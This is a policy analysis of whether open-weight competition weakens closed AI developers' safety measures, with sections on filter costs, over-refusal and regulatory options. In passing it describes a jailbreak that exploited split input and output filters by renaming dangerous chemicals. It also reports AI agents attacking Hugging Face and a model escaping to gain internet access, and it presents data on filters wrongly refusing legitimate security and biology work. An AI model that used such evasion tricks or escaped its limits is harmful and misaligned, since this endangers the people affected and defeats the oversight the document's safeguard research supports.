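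The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework had a broader condition. They recommended some measures for the whole industry and made Google's adoption of them partly dependent on whether other developers adopted them too. They did not commit Google to announcing publicly when it declined to adopt a measure for that reason, so outsiders would have trouble telling when the condition had affected Google's decisions.

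Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for increasingly dangerous models, once had a clause much like OpenAI's. Under that clause, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones, on the grounds that doing so would add little to the risk. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

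Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy and dropped its commitment to stop training more powerful models if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation group METR, lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share, so Anthropic was giving up a central one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

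This is the best evidence that competition can weaken a closed developer's commitments, but it doesn't tie the change to open weights. Kaplan spoke of competitors in general, and in early 2026 Anthropic's closest competitors were OpenAI and Google, which keep their best models closed. Anthropic also gave up a promise about its future conduct without switching off a filter or training Claude to refuse less.

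### Other signs of loosening

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who worked on preparedness at OpenAI, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". OpenAI's framework similarly explains that the company now releases improved models more often and needs tests that can keep up. Automated tests may be as good as slower ones, but a company in less of a hurry could have run both. OpenAI's strongest rivals for most of that period were closed developers, so they are more likely than open-weight developers to have caused the hurry.

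In the same framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a list for further research. It said that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules and investigations. It also pointed out that building a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and material that is very hard to get. These reasons are unrelated to rivals and could be incomplete, but removing the categories would hardly have helped OpenAI compete with a cheap open-weight model.

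A reported reorganisation in 2026 is harder to assess. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Even if the report was right, OpenAI may have moved staff without removing a safeguard, depending on whether the tests continued and who could still delay a release.

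Competition from cheap Chinese models has had a clearer effect on prices than on safeguards. Liu reported price cuts by OpenAI, for example. Lower prices leave less money for safeguards, so a company might cut safeguards later, but customers who leave because of cost are more likely to return for a lower price than for a weaker filter.

### Stricter safeguards in 2026

Closed developers tightened their controls most visibly on hacking, where open-weight models were catching up fastest. If competition from these models were already pushing closed developers to cut safeguards, the cuts would most likely appear there.

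In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could use its hacking skills to secure their own software. No open-weight model was comparable at the time, which made the restriction more worthwhile because attackers could not download an equivalent. Anthropic also faced little risk of losing customers to an open model with the same skills, though it gave up sales to everyone it kept out.

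In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with added safeguards that pass some risky requests to a weaker model. Access became much wider, but the rules for using the model stayed strict. Competition may have encouraged Anthropic to move from a restricted release to a public one within two months, but the strongest competing model for hacking was OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3 did not appear until August. Anthropic could have been anticipating such a model, but it has not said so.

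Fable 5's safeguards were strict enough that Anthropic lost some legitimate work, reportedly including Hugging Face's investigation in July. Anthropic could respond by letting verified security teams do more. It would then refuse fewer requests, but protection would not necessarily be weaker, because Anthropic would be checking the customer instead of blocking the request. OpenAI counts trusted access as a safeguard in its framework, alongside refusals and monitoring. A developer's changes would support the fifth premise only if it loosened its filters for everyone, or for customers it had not checked.

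The US government also caused some of the tightening by imposing export controls on Anthropic's models in June and asking OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. These restrictions are weak evidence of what either company would have chosen under competitive pressure alone.

OpenAI tightened its own controls after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, named that incident and early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking, which is above "High". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported several changes:

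- OpenAI paused about two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and put its largest training run on hold.
- It required monitoring during reinforcement learning for all its more capable models. The monitors check every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity.
- It had already applied the monitoring since 7 August whenever Astra used tools.

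The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI accepted this increase even though it was competing with cheap Chinese models. But it had a strong reason of its own to do so, because it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

An open-weight developer could monitor its training in the same way, since it still has sole control of the model at that stage. If it doesn't, its savings come from being less careful, not from publishing weights. A developer that pays for monitoring would also be at a cost disadvantage against a careless closed developer.

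OpenAI went further in the autumn. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable, an aspiration. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and cut off live internet access during frontier training. It had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools.

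Most of these measures protect against a model that acts on its own, while the escape argument is mainly about customers who misuse one. OpenAI could keep tightening its training controls and still allow customers to do more. It also expanded its monitoring of external use, which is closer to the safeguards that users might try to escape.

### How much competition held them back

The stricter rules don't prove that competition had no effect, because developers might have done even more without it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, reports that OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to others. OpenAI had reason to emphasise this disadvantage, because it was asking other labs to accept shared limits. It also paused despite the pressure it described,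 so its remarks don't show that competition made it lower its safeguards.

The rivals were probably other leading labs, most of which are closed. A pause of less than two weeks matters most to a company whose nearest competitor is only weeks behind. An open-weight developer that trails by several months would still be behind when the pause ended, although repeated pauses could help it catch up.

Small reductions in safeguards would be much harder to detect than a pause. A developer can make a filter slightly less sensitive without telling anyone, and customers would notice only that the service refused them less often. The change might be an improvement if the filter had been blocking harmless requests. Repeating CAISI's September 2025 jailbreak test on each new model, with the public service's filters on, could reveal a decline. To connect the decline to open weights, investigators would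 need to check whether it followed the release of a strong open model and whether it was largest in the subjects where that model had caught up.

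## What penalty is left for closed developers?

Today's safety laws cost a large closed developer very little compared with what it spends on building models, and filters have become cheap to run. Wrong refusals are a bigger penalty, because although they rarely affect ordinary businesses, they can make a closed model nearly useless for some work in security and biology. The remaining penalty is therefore probably small on average and large in a few uses, although nobody has measured all of its parts together.

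For a given amount of use, the penalty is:

(C + L for the closed model) − (C + L for the open model) − W

- C is the cost of complying with safety rules, including the cost of running filters.
- L is the value that customers lose when a model refuses legitimate requests or reaches them late.
- W is the extra amount buyers will pay for the closed model's safeguards, support and legal cover.

W excludes what buyers pay for a more capable model, and the formula excludes price gaps unrelated to safety. Suppose C and L together come to $4 per $100 of use for a closed model and $1 for an open one. The penalty is $3 if buyers will pay nothing for the closed model's safeguards and support, but −$2 if they will pay $5, which gives the closed developer an advantage.

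Closed developers chose many of their safeguards themselves, so the formula measures more than the effect of the law. Isolating that effect would mean counting only the costs and benefits that the law added.

### Compliance costs and training budgets

No public estimate seems to exist of what developers pay to comply with California's SB 53 or the final EU Code of Practice. The closest European figures are in the *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that favoured strict rules. The analysis estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation. Its estimate includes outside evaluations, documentation, a quality management system, and five extra staff working for at least three months on each model.

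| Training compute | Cost of building the model | Cost of compliance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 operations | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

These shares look small partly because the cost of building a model includes the full price of hardware that the developer can reuse. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that count only the hardware and energy used up by one training run, and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars. €1.4 million is about half a percent of a $300 million run. The €1.4 million estimate also leaves out filters and monitoring after release.

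In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The method is crude, and the bill they read still contained duties that New York later dropped. Rinehart opposed the bill and warned that official cost estimates tend to be too low, but even his highest figure implies a low cost. The American Enterprise Institute quotes an official wage of $100.61 an hour for lawyers, so 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000. With outside lawyers at $1,000 an hour, the cost would be $2.8 million.

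Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Compliance costs on the scale of these estimates would be a tiny fraction of that.

Developers were also doing much of the work before the laws required it. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* reviewed the safety frameworks and model cards of more than a dozen companies and found precedents for measures in a draft of the Code. A developer that already tests its models thoroughly mainly has to pay for extra record-keeping, while one that doesn't must also pay for testing.

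The cost of good tests is rising, though. Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that a harder hacking test would need unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 50 of them would cost up to $5 million, more than any of the compliance estimates above.

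Most of these costs cancel out in the formula because the EU and state laws also apply to open-weight developers above the thresholds. The European Parliament's draft would also have covered open models. The remaining penalty for closed developers is the paperwork that the EU does not require of smaller open models, and the cost of anything a developer does after release.

### What the filters cost to run

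Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on filters. Its Constitutional Classifiers are small AI models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a rise of 0.38 percentage points that Anthropic said was not statistically significant.

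A 23.7% overhead would be a serious handicap against a cheap rival, but it fell sharply within a year, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The old system used one filter for questions and another for answers, and attackers learned to exploit the gap between them. For instance, they could tell the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked harmless on its own. A single filter that read both sides of the conversation caught more of these attacks but required 50% more computation.

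Anthropic then added a simple program called a probe to screen conversations before the full filter. The probe looks for suspicious conversations using internal numbers that the model produces as it writes and normally discards, so it needs almost no extra computation. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the full filter.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Share of real requests refused | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attack attempts |
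|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One filter for both | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a filter | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% for the final system. The system refused one request in 2,000 during a month of real traffic, and some of those requests may have been dangerous, so the rate of wrong refusals could be lower. These are Anthropic's own figures for its product, but the testing was extensive. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness.

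### Wrong refusals on the 2026 models

Few conversations are about weapons, so a weapons filter can easily avoid disrupting most customers. A hacking filter is more likely to disrupt them because it has to screen conversations about software, which is a large part of what customers use these models for.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for hacking, biology, chemistry and some AI research. It set them to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. In Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers the blocked requests, while API customers get a refusal unless they turn on that fallback. Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the one in 2,000 for the weapons filter.

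Independent testers found that the effect depended almost entirely on the subject. The newsletter article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects their results. Vals AI, a testing company, gave Fable 5 an overall score of 75.14% when the weaker model could answer the questions Fable 5 refused, and 74.92% when every refusal counted as a failure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. It refused nearly all of Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity.

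Some customers couldn't tell when they were getting less than the full model, because Anthropic at first hid one set of safeguards. It did so because hidden filters are harder for attackers to probe and can be narrower. It later called this "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026), and made the switches to the weaker model visible. Anthropic also says it charges customers for some blocked biology requests, to discourage people from testing the filter repeatedly, but not for hacking requests that it blocks before the model begins to answer.

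The filters have since become more precise. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health questions and schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so the model was still no use for professional drug research. Fable 5.1, released in September, had 60% fewer false alarms from its hacking filters, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'*.

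Comparing the same model under different safeguards shows the remaining penalty. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners, is Fable 5.1 with looser filters. On a test of long computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Anthropic figures quoted by Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools. The filters lowered the public version's score by about five points, but it still beat every other model in the comparison.

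Better filters cannot remove all of this loss, because Anthropic blocks some legitimate work on purpose. Anthropic says Fable 5 should refuse penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own systems, until it can check who is asking. For a legitimate customer, that refusal is as wrong as one caused by a filter's mistake. Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as work the filters should allow, but closed models refused to help Hugging Face with that work in July.

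### What a month's delay costs

The federal review can take up to 30 days, and open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking capability. If the review delayed every closed model by a month and open models weren't delayed, the closed models' lead would shrink to three to six months. Customers could still use the previous closed model while they waited, so they would lose only a month of the improvement. A developer that ran its own final tests during the review would lose less than a month.

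A suspension can be more disruptive than a late launch. When the export controls took effect on 12 June, Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone, three days after releasing it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says access returned on 1 July, almost three weeks after the withdrawal. In the meantime, customers who had already moved work to the model had to move it back.

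A developer can also shorten the delay by accepting more wrong refusals. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because perfecting the filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Programmers got the model earlier as a result, but biologists had harmless requests refused. Adding the longest possible delay to the highest possible refusal rate would therefore overstate the penalty.

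### Will buyers pay for safeguards?

W is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Businesses still spend more on closed models than on open ones, but that may be because closed models are more capable. Many companies in the 2024 Menlo survey named security and safety as a reason for changing models, but their answers don't show how much they would pay for it.

The response to data retention is better evidence of what large buyers want. To look for misuse, Anthropic required all Fable 5 customers to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. This safeguard made the product worse for customers with confidential data. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, whose reasoning test uses secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on the model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned buyers that safety monitoring and possible government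 access had become "adjacent concepts".

Anthropic changed the terms with Fable 5.1, and customers will be able to keep the logs in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's systems check them for misuse. The Stack reports that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that more than 100 customers helped with the design, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally important. The article adds that these customers selected themselves and do not represent the market. Their involvement suggests that big regulated companies will accept monitoring to use the best models, but it is weaker evidence that they would pay extra to be monitored.

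Business customers may pay more readily for protections that help them directly, such as a support contract or a promise to cover certain legal claims. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all offered business customers some protection against copyright claims over what their models produce. A company that downloads weights under a permissive licence normally gets no such promise from the developer, though a company that hosts the model might offer one.

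Insurers could reward safeguards by charging less to companies whose models have them. But insurers would need to know that the safeguards work, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders have no reliable way to check what leading developers say about their own safety. Until outsiders can check those claims, a careful developer will have trouble charging for its safety work.

### Two customers

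An example shows how much the penalty can vary. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A task that uses 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens therefore costs $10, and $1,000 buys 100 such tasks. The token prices and the 1% filter overhead come from Anthropic, and every other figure here is an assumption chosen only to illustrate the method.

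The ordinary business uses the model for office work and programming. The filter wrongly blocks one task in 200, and each blocked task costs the business $20 in staff time. The security researcher tests clients' systems. The filter blocks 30 of the researcher's 100 tasks, and each blocked task costs $50 to do another way. An open model would refuse one in 1,000 of the business's tasks and two in 100 of the researcher's.

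For both customers, a new closed model would be worth an extra $60 per 100 tasks and would stay the newest for six months. A one-month delay would cost them a sixth of that benefit, or $10. The business will pay $30 extra for safeguards, support and legal cover, and the researcher will pay $10. The last column shows the same researcher after the developer has checked their identity and loosened the filter so that it blocks only three tasks.

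| Per $1,000 of closed-model use | Business | Researcher | Vetted researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed: tests and paperwork | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Closed: running filters | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Closed: wrong refusals | $10 | $1,500 | $150 |
| Closed: delay | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Open: tests and paperwork | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Open: wrong refusals | −$2 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Extra amount the buyer will pay | −$30 | −$10 | −$10 |
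| **Residual penalty** | **−$2** | **$1,410** | **$60** |

The penalty for the business is slightly negative, but only on the assumption that it would pay $30 extra. If it would pay nothing extra, the penalty would be $28, or 2.8% of the price. AISI found far larger price gaps between open and closed models, so even a $28 penalty would seldom change which model the business chose.

For the unvetted researcher, the penalty is larger than the price of the closed model, so even a free model would leave them $410 worse off on these terms. Vetting removes almost all of the penalty, but the researcher would have to spend time proving who they are, which may be harder for a freelancer than for a bank.

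If researchers like this one accounted for 1% of use and businesses for the rest, the average penalty would be about $12 per $1,000. A regulator could see such a low average and conclude that the problem is trivial, while the people who test hospital and bank systems move to open models.

A researcher whose closed model blocks 30 of 100 tasks might move only those 30 to an open model. The closed developer would then lose 30% of the researcher's spending and would no longer see the requests it most wanted to monitor.

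### If the rules become stricter

A stricter law would raise the cost of tests and paperwork, and Illinois's yearly audits will be an early example. A large developer would hardly notice the increase, but a small closed developer has fewer sales over which to spread it. The Future Society estimates that compliance takes a share of the budget nearly 20 times as large for a model trained with 10^24 operations as for one trained with 10^26.

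Refusals of harmless requests would probably grow fastest. If developers are punished for letting dangerous requests through but not for blocking harmless ones, they have good reason to block anything doubtful. Larger fines would add to that pressure. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a $300 million training run, the maximum fines would have been $30 million and $90 million, compared with SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

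Government pressure has already had this effect once. The June export controls followed a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, as could several weaker closed models. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that it would interrupt harmless programming work more often. The filter made Fable 5 somewhat less useful to customers, but attackers could still get the same help by downloading Kimi K2.7 for free.

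A longer review would also shorten closed developers' lead over open-weight models. A 90-day delay would cut a lead of four to seven months to between one and four months. If the lead were only about a month, many customers might not think the newest closed model worth paying for.

A law that required the filters to cover more subjects would not necessarily make them much more expensive to run. Most of the cost comes from the conversations that need a second look, so it depends mainly on the share of traffic that the probe passes on. That share was 5.5% for weapons and would probably be higher for a subject as common as software.

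### Costs that move to whoever runs the model

By running an open model itself, a company avoids the closed developer's filters and retention rules, but it takes on work the closed developer would have done: securing the servers, watching for misuse by its own staff and customers, and installing repaired versions when the open model's developer publishes them. The cost of this work belongs on the open model's side of the formula, and a comparison of API prices leaves it out.

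Most of the legal duties do not pass to the model's user, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms for New York. But the EU's documentation exemption can create work for the user, since a bank that wants to know how a smaller open model behaves may have to test it from scratch.

A company with the weights could build the same kind of filter as Anthropic's, since it can read the model's internal numbers and train a probe on them. Running the filter would cost little, but it would be expensive to collect training examples, hire people to attack the filter and repeat the work when the company changes models. A hosting company could spread that expense over thousands of customers, but a firm that runs one model for its own staff could not.

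Many users of open models will do without safety filters. A firm that uses an open model to sort invoices has little need for a weapons filter and saves money by leaving it out. A host that sells access to strangers makes the same saving, but the people whom those strangers might attack bear the risk.

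## What could bring open-weight models under the same rules?

Governments could hold open-weight and closed developers to the same safety standard before release, while each developer still has the only copies of its model. After publication, governments could put duties on the companies that distribute and host the weights, which would cover much business use, including that of Chinese models. None of the current proposals covers copies that people already run on their own machines. An attacker could keep using GLM-5.3 under any of them, so the proposals matter mainly for models that developers have not yet published.

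### One test for every form of release

MacCarthy and Amodei both want safety tests for highly capable models, whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights. MacCarthy would also make the developer reduce the risks to an acceptable level. A government can enforce the developer's duties before release. The federal review exempts open models, so an American company can avoid it by promising to publish. Under these proposals it no longer could, though a company outside American jurisdiction could still ignore the rules.

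The same test would often lead to different results. Suppose an open-weight and a closed developer each train a model that can break into a well-defended company. The closed developer may pass by adding filters and checking its customers. The open-weight developer would have to remove the ability or keep the weights private, and it could fairly call this a ban on the most capable open models. The regulator would answer that the same people are at risk, and that a developer who gives up control has fewer ways to protect them. That answer is more convincing for biology than for hacking, because developers can remove dangerous biology from a model more cleanly.

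An American developer might also object to being barred from publishing a model that is no more dangerous than one already available from China. Blocking the release would hurt the developer without taking anything away from attackers. The regulator could take existing models into account, but then every release would raise the danger allowed in the next. Özcan and colleagues found this flaw in OpenAI's standard for gpt-oss. The regulator could limit the problem by comparing every new model with a fixed baseline, such as the models available on 1 January 2027. Ten small increases in danger would then count as one large one. But the baseline would become less realistic every year, and foreign developers might not have to meet it.

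In the US, a power to block publication could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. The Supreme Court set a precedent in 1965, when it ruled that a state could require a licence to show a film only if the censor decided quickly and a court could promptly review a refusal. A 30-day limit on model reviews and a right of appeal would follow the same pattern.

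### Duties on repositories and hosts

Tests would achieve little if developers could publish models that failed them, so MacCarthy would ban those models from the American market and enforce the ban through repositories and cloud companies. These companies know different things about their users, so they could not all carry out the same duties:

| Company | What it can see | What a law could require |
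|---|---|---|
| Repository | The files, and the accounts that upload them | Refuse models that failed or skipped a test, and take down copies of them |
| Host selling access to a model | The customer's account, requests and answers | Filter requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts |
| Cloud company renting out servers | The customer's identity and how much computing they use, but normally not their requests | Check the identity of customers who rent enough hardware to run a large model |

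Requiring hosts to run safety checks would do the most to stop users from avoiding those checks by switching to open-weight models. A criminal who asked a host for code to attack a hospital would face the kind of checks that a closed service makes. EU rules on general-purpose models and the state safety laws currently require none from a host. Running the filters need not cost much, judging by Anthropic's figure of about 1%, though each host would have to build or buy them. The hospital's own security team might also be refused everywhere, so the law would need to give verified defenders a way to get help. Otherwise, it would push them towards private copies, as happened with Hugging Face in July.

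Governments can test an open-weight model without a foreign developer's cooperation, because they can download it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way. A rule requiring American hosts to wait for such a test would have kept GLM-5.3 off their services for about three weeks, from the release of its weights in late August until CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. People had put altered copies online within days, so the rule would have delayed businesses much more than attackers.

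Copies could also spread without the main repositories. At two bytes per parameter, an 816-billion-parameter model such as Muse Spark Open fills about 1.6 terabytes, and a version compressed to half a byte per parameter fills about 400 gigabytes. Someone with an ordinary 100-megabit connection could download the smaller file from a file-sharing network in about nine hours. MacCarthy replies that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where most companies would not want to look for them. He is probably right about companies, which answer to lawyers and auditors. Criminals already buy access to closed models from illegal resellers, and could buy access to banned open models the same way. They would pay more and run a greater risk of being caught, which might deter the less committed.

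Losing access to the US market is also a weak threat against a developer that earns nothing from American downloads. Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing for their models, so a ban would hurt the two American companies more than it would hurt Alibaba. A ban would have more effect on developers that sell API access in the US or want American businesses to adopt their models.

MacCarthy concedes that American law cannot easily reach offshore companies, data centres and customers, so he looks to cooperation with China. The two governments already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres. He argues that the US would have more leverage in safety talks if it could offer market access in return for compliance, and that exempting open models gives this leverage away.

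### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

The Centre for Future Generations proposes tiered release, in which developers may open a model further as they show that doing so is safe. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, whereas in an ordinary government test, officials have to find the danger. Özcan and colleagues want public AI safety institutes to set the risk thresholds and testing methods, and they recommend safety cases as a way to present the evidence. They would prefer formal international standards but think the bodies that write them are too slow for AI.

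A scheme might have four steps:

1. The developer gives selected testers access through an API.
2. It opens the API to the public, with filters and monitoring.
3. It lets customers fine-tune the model on its own servers.
4. It publishes the weights.

The third step would show how easily customers can remove the model's refusals, at a stage when the developer can still stop them. Some developers already use shorter versions of this sequence voluntarily, as Mistral did with Large 4 and Z.ai with GLM-5.3.

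A clean record on a monitored service may be weak evidence of what will happen after the developer publishes the weights, because attackers have good reason to wait for the download. The developer also can't undo publication if the evidence turns out to be wrong. A sensible scheme would therefore require stronger evidence for publication than for any earlier step, including tests on a copy of the model with its refusals deliberately removed. It would also avoid sending weights to a large group of trusted partners. Meta tried that with the first Llama model in 2023, and someone leaked the weights online within about a week.

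Tiered release would stop a developer from escaping scrutiny by publishing early, but only if it were compulsory. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. They also warn the EU's AI Office against letting the AI Act lead to rigorous scrutiny for closed models and little for similarly capable open ones. Above the compute threshold, the Act imposes the same safety duties on both, so any such gap would come from how the office enforces them.

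### American export controls

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreign countries or people. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are publication itself, the supply of advanced chips, and dealings with particular companies.

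A January 2025 US rule controlled the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule did not apply to any model that had been "published". The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the department does not enforce it.

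If Congress or the department removed the exception for published models, a developer would need an export licence to post weights online, since people in every country could download them. A Just Security article argues that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the US. It favours assessing models one by one. If a licence depended on such an assessment, the developer would in effect have to pass a safety test under export law.

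The controls imposed on Anthropic in June show how a restriction on one developer can help another. The day after the controls took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as a model without borders, according to an essay in Lawfare. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the particular technique that had alarmed officials, but overall the best open models were still months behind Anthropic's.

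Chip controls act earlier, by making it harder for a foreign developer to train a powerful model. They would apply equally to closed and open developers, and would hinder harmless models as well as dangerous ones. A second essay in Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but can no longer decide who leads in AI, because developers everywhere share and adapt open weights. The controls may even have encouraged openness. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains that China cannot accumulate hardware as the US does, so it compensates by releasing models that developers around the world then improve.

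Washington can also add a company to the Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before sending it controlled goods or technology. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought in July that the administration was certain to list some Chinese technology companies. But the list restricts what a company can buy and does not by itself stop Americans from downloading its models. The US listed Z.ai in January 2025, and the company has since published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

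### Beijing's controls

China may be better placed than the US to control what Chinese developers publish. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but excludes access through an API. The controls would therefore burden open-weight models more than closed ones, whereas the escape argument assumes that rules burden closed models more. A Chinese developer that wanted to avoid the controls would have a reason to keep its weights private and sell access.

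Less than a week later, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration matters mainly as a sign of more oversight. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply, though it is not doing so.

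In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw the draft as a possible shift away from China's long embrace of open weights. It is too early to be sure. Before the draft appeared, Webster (2026) wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China had not decided how to balance openness with control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable.

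These controls could stop a Chinese developer from publishing a dangerous model, which no American law can do reliably. But the draft is meant to protect technology that Beijing considers vital to national security and to its competition with Washington. Officials could block a harmless model with a valuable training method and approve one that readily helps foreign hackers. The controls would serve safety only if China added safety tests to the approval process. The US could ask for those tests in negotiations, but it would have trouble doing so while it exempts its own open models from review.

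### Government purchasing

The Republican chairs of the two House committees that investigated Airbnb and DoorDash recommend barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Agencies and contractors would have to comply, and the government could enforce the rule by refusing or cancelling contracts, without controlling model repositories or needing China's help.

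Contractors might unknowingly break the rule by writing software with a tool whose Chinese origins aren't public, as was initially the case with Cursor's Composer 2. Suppliers would therefore have to declare which model their product is based on. That seems a modest burden, since the company that chose the model knows which one it is.

A ban based on nationality is also a poor substitute for a safety rule. A contractor could comply by replacing a well-tested Chinese model with a carelessly developed American one. A test for misuse would not address the chairs' other concerns about Chinese models, such as the difficulty of removing them later. But if the aim is to keep agencies from using models with weak safeguards, the contract should require test results wherever the model was developed.

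Hedlin would use government purchasing to reward safer models. He wants the agencies that benefit most from adapting and running models themselves to prefer secure American open-weight models over closed ones. Either policy would affect only organisations that want government business, not attackers.

### Paying for safer open models

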